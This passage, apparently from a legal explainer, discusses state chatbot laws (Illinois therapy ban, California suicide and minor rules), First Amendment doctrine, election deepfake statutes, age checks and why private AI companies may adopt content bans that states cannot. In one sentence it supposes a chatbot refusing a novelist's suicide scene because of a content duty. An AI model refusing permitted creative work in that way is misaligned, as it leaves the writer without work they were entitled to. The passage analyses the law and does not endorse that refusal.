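General chatbots are an even larger gap. Someone in Chicago can ask ChatGPT what to do about a panic attack, and OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots for help* reports that more people are trying AI for mental health while therapists are in short supply. The ban has had some effect, since the Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, a mental health support app, had stopped serving people in Illinois. Ash's withdrawal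 doesn't show whether its users found a therapist, turned to ChatGPT or went without help.

California's rule on suicide reaches more conversations, but it requires the operator to judge what users say. A classifier might wrongly flag a novelist's scene as a cry for help. If the chatbot only added a crisis line's number, the novelist would lose very little. But the chatbot might refuse to write the scene, because the operator must also try to prevent content about suicide or self-harm.

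Other duties apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor. It must then tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images. A company that avoids finding out its users' ages may escape these duties, but one that predicts ages, as OpenAI does, may find it harder to claim it didn't know a user was a minor.

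Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that damages claims could be large. An operator that failed to remind 10,000 minors to take a break could owe $10 million if each could show an injury. It could be difficult to prove that a missed reminder injured anyone.

Operators will report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A rising number could mean that more users were in distress or that the operator had made its classifier more sensitive. An earlier version of the bill would have helped distinguish the two by requiring regular outside audits, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, but the final law doesn't require them.

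### Why American law treats both kinds with suspicion

Laws on what chatbots may write must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits how far American governments can restrict speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to a law they consider content-based. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail this test.

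*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) shows how broadly the courts use the term "content-based". Gilbert, Arizona, let people put up ideological signs of up to 20 square feet for as long as they liked. A sign directing people to an event was limited to six square feet and could go up only 12 hours beforehand. A small church with no building of its own repeatedly broke the time limit with signs for its Sunday services. The town had nothing against the church's beliefs, but the Supreme Court ruled against the town because its rules depended on what a sign was about.

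A state law copying OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages would be content-based in this sense, and so would one copying Anthropic's ban on false election information. Both laws would face strict scrutiny, even though the difference between a category ban and a content-based rule matters a great deal to a provider.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on election spending by corporations and unions, partly on the grounds that restrictions on particular speakers are often a way to control what people hear. It upheld a requirement to disclose who paid for election advertisements. A law requiring campaigns to label AI-written texts might therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one banning campaigns from sending them, though American courts have also struck down some compulsory notices.

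Illinois could argue that its law regulates a profession and only incidentally affects speech. In 2018 the Supreme Court accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when it involves speech, but refused to treat everything professionals say as less protected. A chatbot's words also might not count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If other courts agreed, states would have much more freedom to regulate chatbots than to regulate human speakers.

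### Election deepfakes

A 2024 California law prohibited people from knowingly and with malice distributing materially deceptive AI-made or altered content about candidates, election officials or voting machines in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice, sued.

The law allowed satire only with a label at least as large as the other text in the video. A label that size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that the state had an interest in honest elections, but found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to. Also in August 2025, he struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes.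 He based that ruling on a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, so he didn't need to decide the free speech question.

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake close to an election if it is realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, the person depicted didn't consent, and the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator challenged this law too. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, because Kohls's labelled parodies probably weren't covered and the legislator had waited too long to sue. The judge didn't rule that the law was constitutional, so its survival is little guidance on how a state should write one. X, the social media company, brought a separate challenge in April 2025.

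The First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. States can still punish fraud and defamation, so they can prosecute the swindler who adds his own payment link to the volunteer's fundraising text. They would find it much harder to ban every misleading claim about a candidate's record.

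A rule against false polling dates is easier to defend. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A claim that the polls open on Wednesday is also much easier to check than a claim that the mayor betrayed the city.

### Age checks on pornography

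*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a user-class rule. Texas requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see most of this material but must prove their age first. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3.

The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that states may already keep such material from children, so they may also require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. The three dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny because the law singles out speech by its content and burdens adults who have a right to it. They left open whether the Texas law could pass that test.

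Someone still has to judge content under this law, because it requires age checks only for sites that pass the one-third threshold. A site that is 30% pornography needs no age check, even though a 15-year-old could find a lot of pornography there.

The ruling gives only limited support to age limits on chatbots, because it depends on the state's existing power to withhold this particular material from minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because minors have free speech rights too and the law doesn't treat violence like pornography. A law that kept 15-year-olds away from sexual role play with a chatbot would resemble the Texas law, but one that kept them from discussing politics or loneliness with it would be much harder to defend.

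### Why a company may adopt a rule that a state may not

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so OpenAI can refuse to write the volunteer's fundraising text, just as a printer can refuse to print a leaflet. Its refusal may even be protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they decide which posts to carry in their feeds. That reasoning might extend to an AI company's decisions about what its model will write, though the case didn't concern AI models.

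Officials can't get around the limits on their power by threatening a company. The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that a government official may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A governor may criticize OpenAI for helping an opponent's campaign, but may not threaten to investigate the company to make it stop.

The usual justification for treating companies differently from states is that people can leave a company. Someone ChatGPT refuses can try another chatbot, while a state's ban covers every chatbot and a court can punish people who ignore it. This argument would weaken if a few companies controlled all the good models and adopted the same ban. Political campaigns in Europe are closer to that position in online advertising, since Google and Meta have both stopped running political ads there.

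### Which bans have survived

The American restriction most like a ban on mass messaging has survived because it applies regardless of what the messages say. Federal law prohibits most automated calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. In 2015 Congress made an exception for calls collecting debts owed to the government. The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members wanted to make automated political calls, argued that this exception made the whole ban content-based and therefore invalid. In 2020 the Supreme Court agreed that the exception was content-based and unconstitutional, but it removed only the exception, so the ban still applied to political calls.

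In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the law's restrictions on artificial voices cover voices made with AI. A state worried about AI-written campaign texts could similarly limit bulk texting by everyone, including shops and charities. That limit would be broader than its concern required, but it would be easier to defend in court than a ban on campaign texts alone.

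Courts have upheld bans on campaigning itself in very small areas. Tennessee banned campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992) even though it applied strict scrutiny. States had a long history of protecting voters from intimidation in this way, and a campaigner could stand farther away.

Minnesota lost a similar case, *Mansky*, over its ban on wearing anything "political" inside a polling place. The Court accepted that the state could restrict what voters wore there, and because a polling place isn't a public forum, the ban had to pass only a lenient test. It still failed because the state couldn't say clearly what "political" meant, which left election workers with no workable way to apply the ban. The state's lawyer told the justices that a shirt printed with the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, could be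 forbidden, while one printed with the First Amendment would be allowed.

European courts put less weight on whether a law singles out a subject. They ask whether the law pursues a legitimate aim and whether the restriction is proportionate. The EU justifies its ban on undressing apps in the same way. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The ban had kept an animal rights group from showing an advertisement about the treatment of primates, though nobody claimed the advertisement was deceptive. The group argued that Britain could have exempted organizations like it. The court accepted Britain's concern that judging advertisers case by case would lead to disputes and arbitrary decisions, and noted that the group could still campaign in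 other media, including online.
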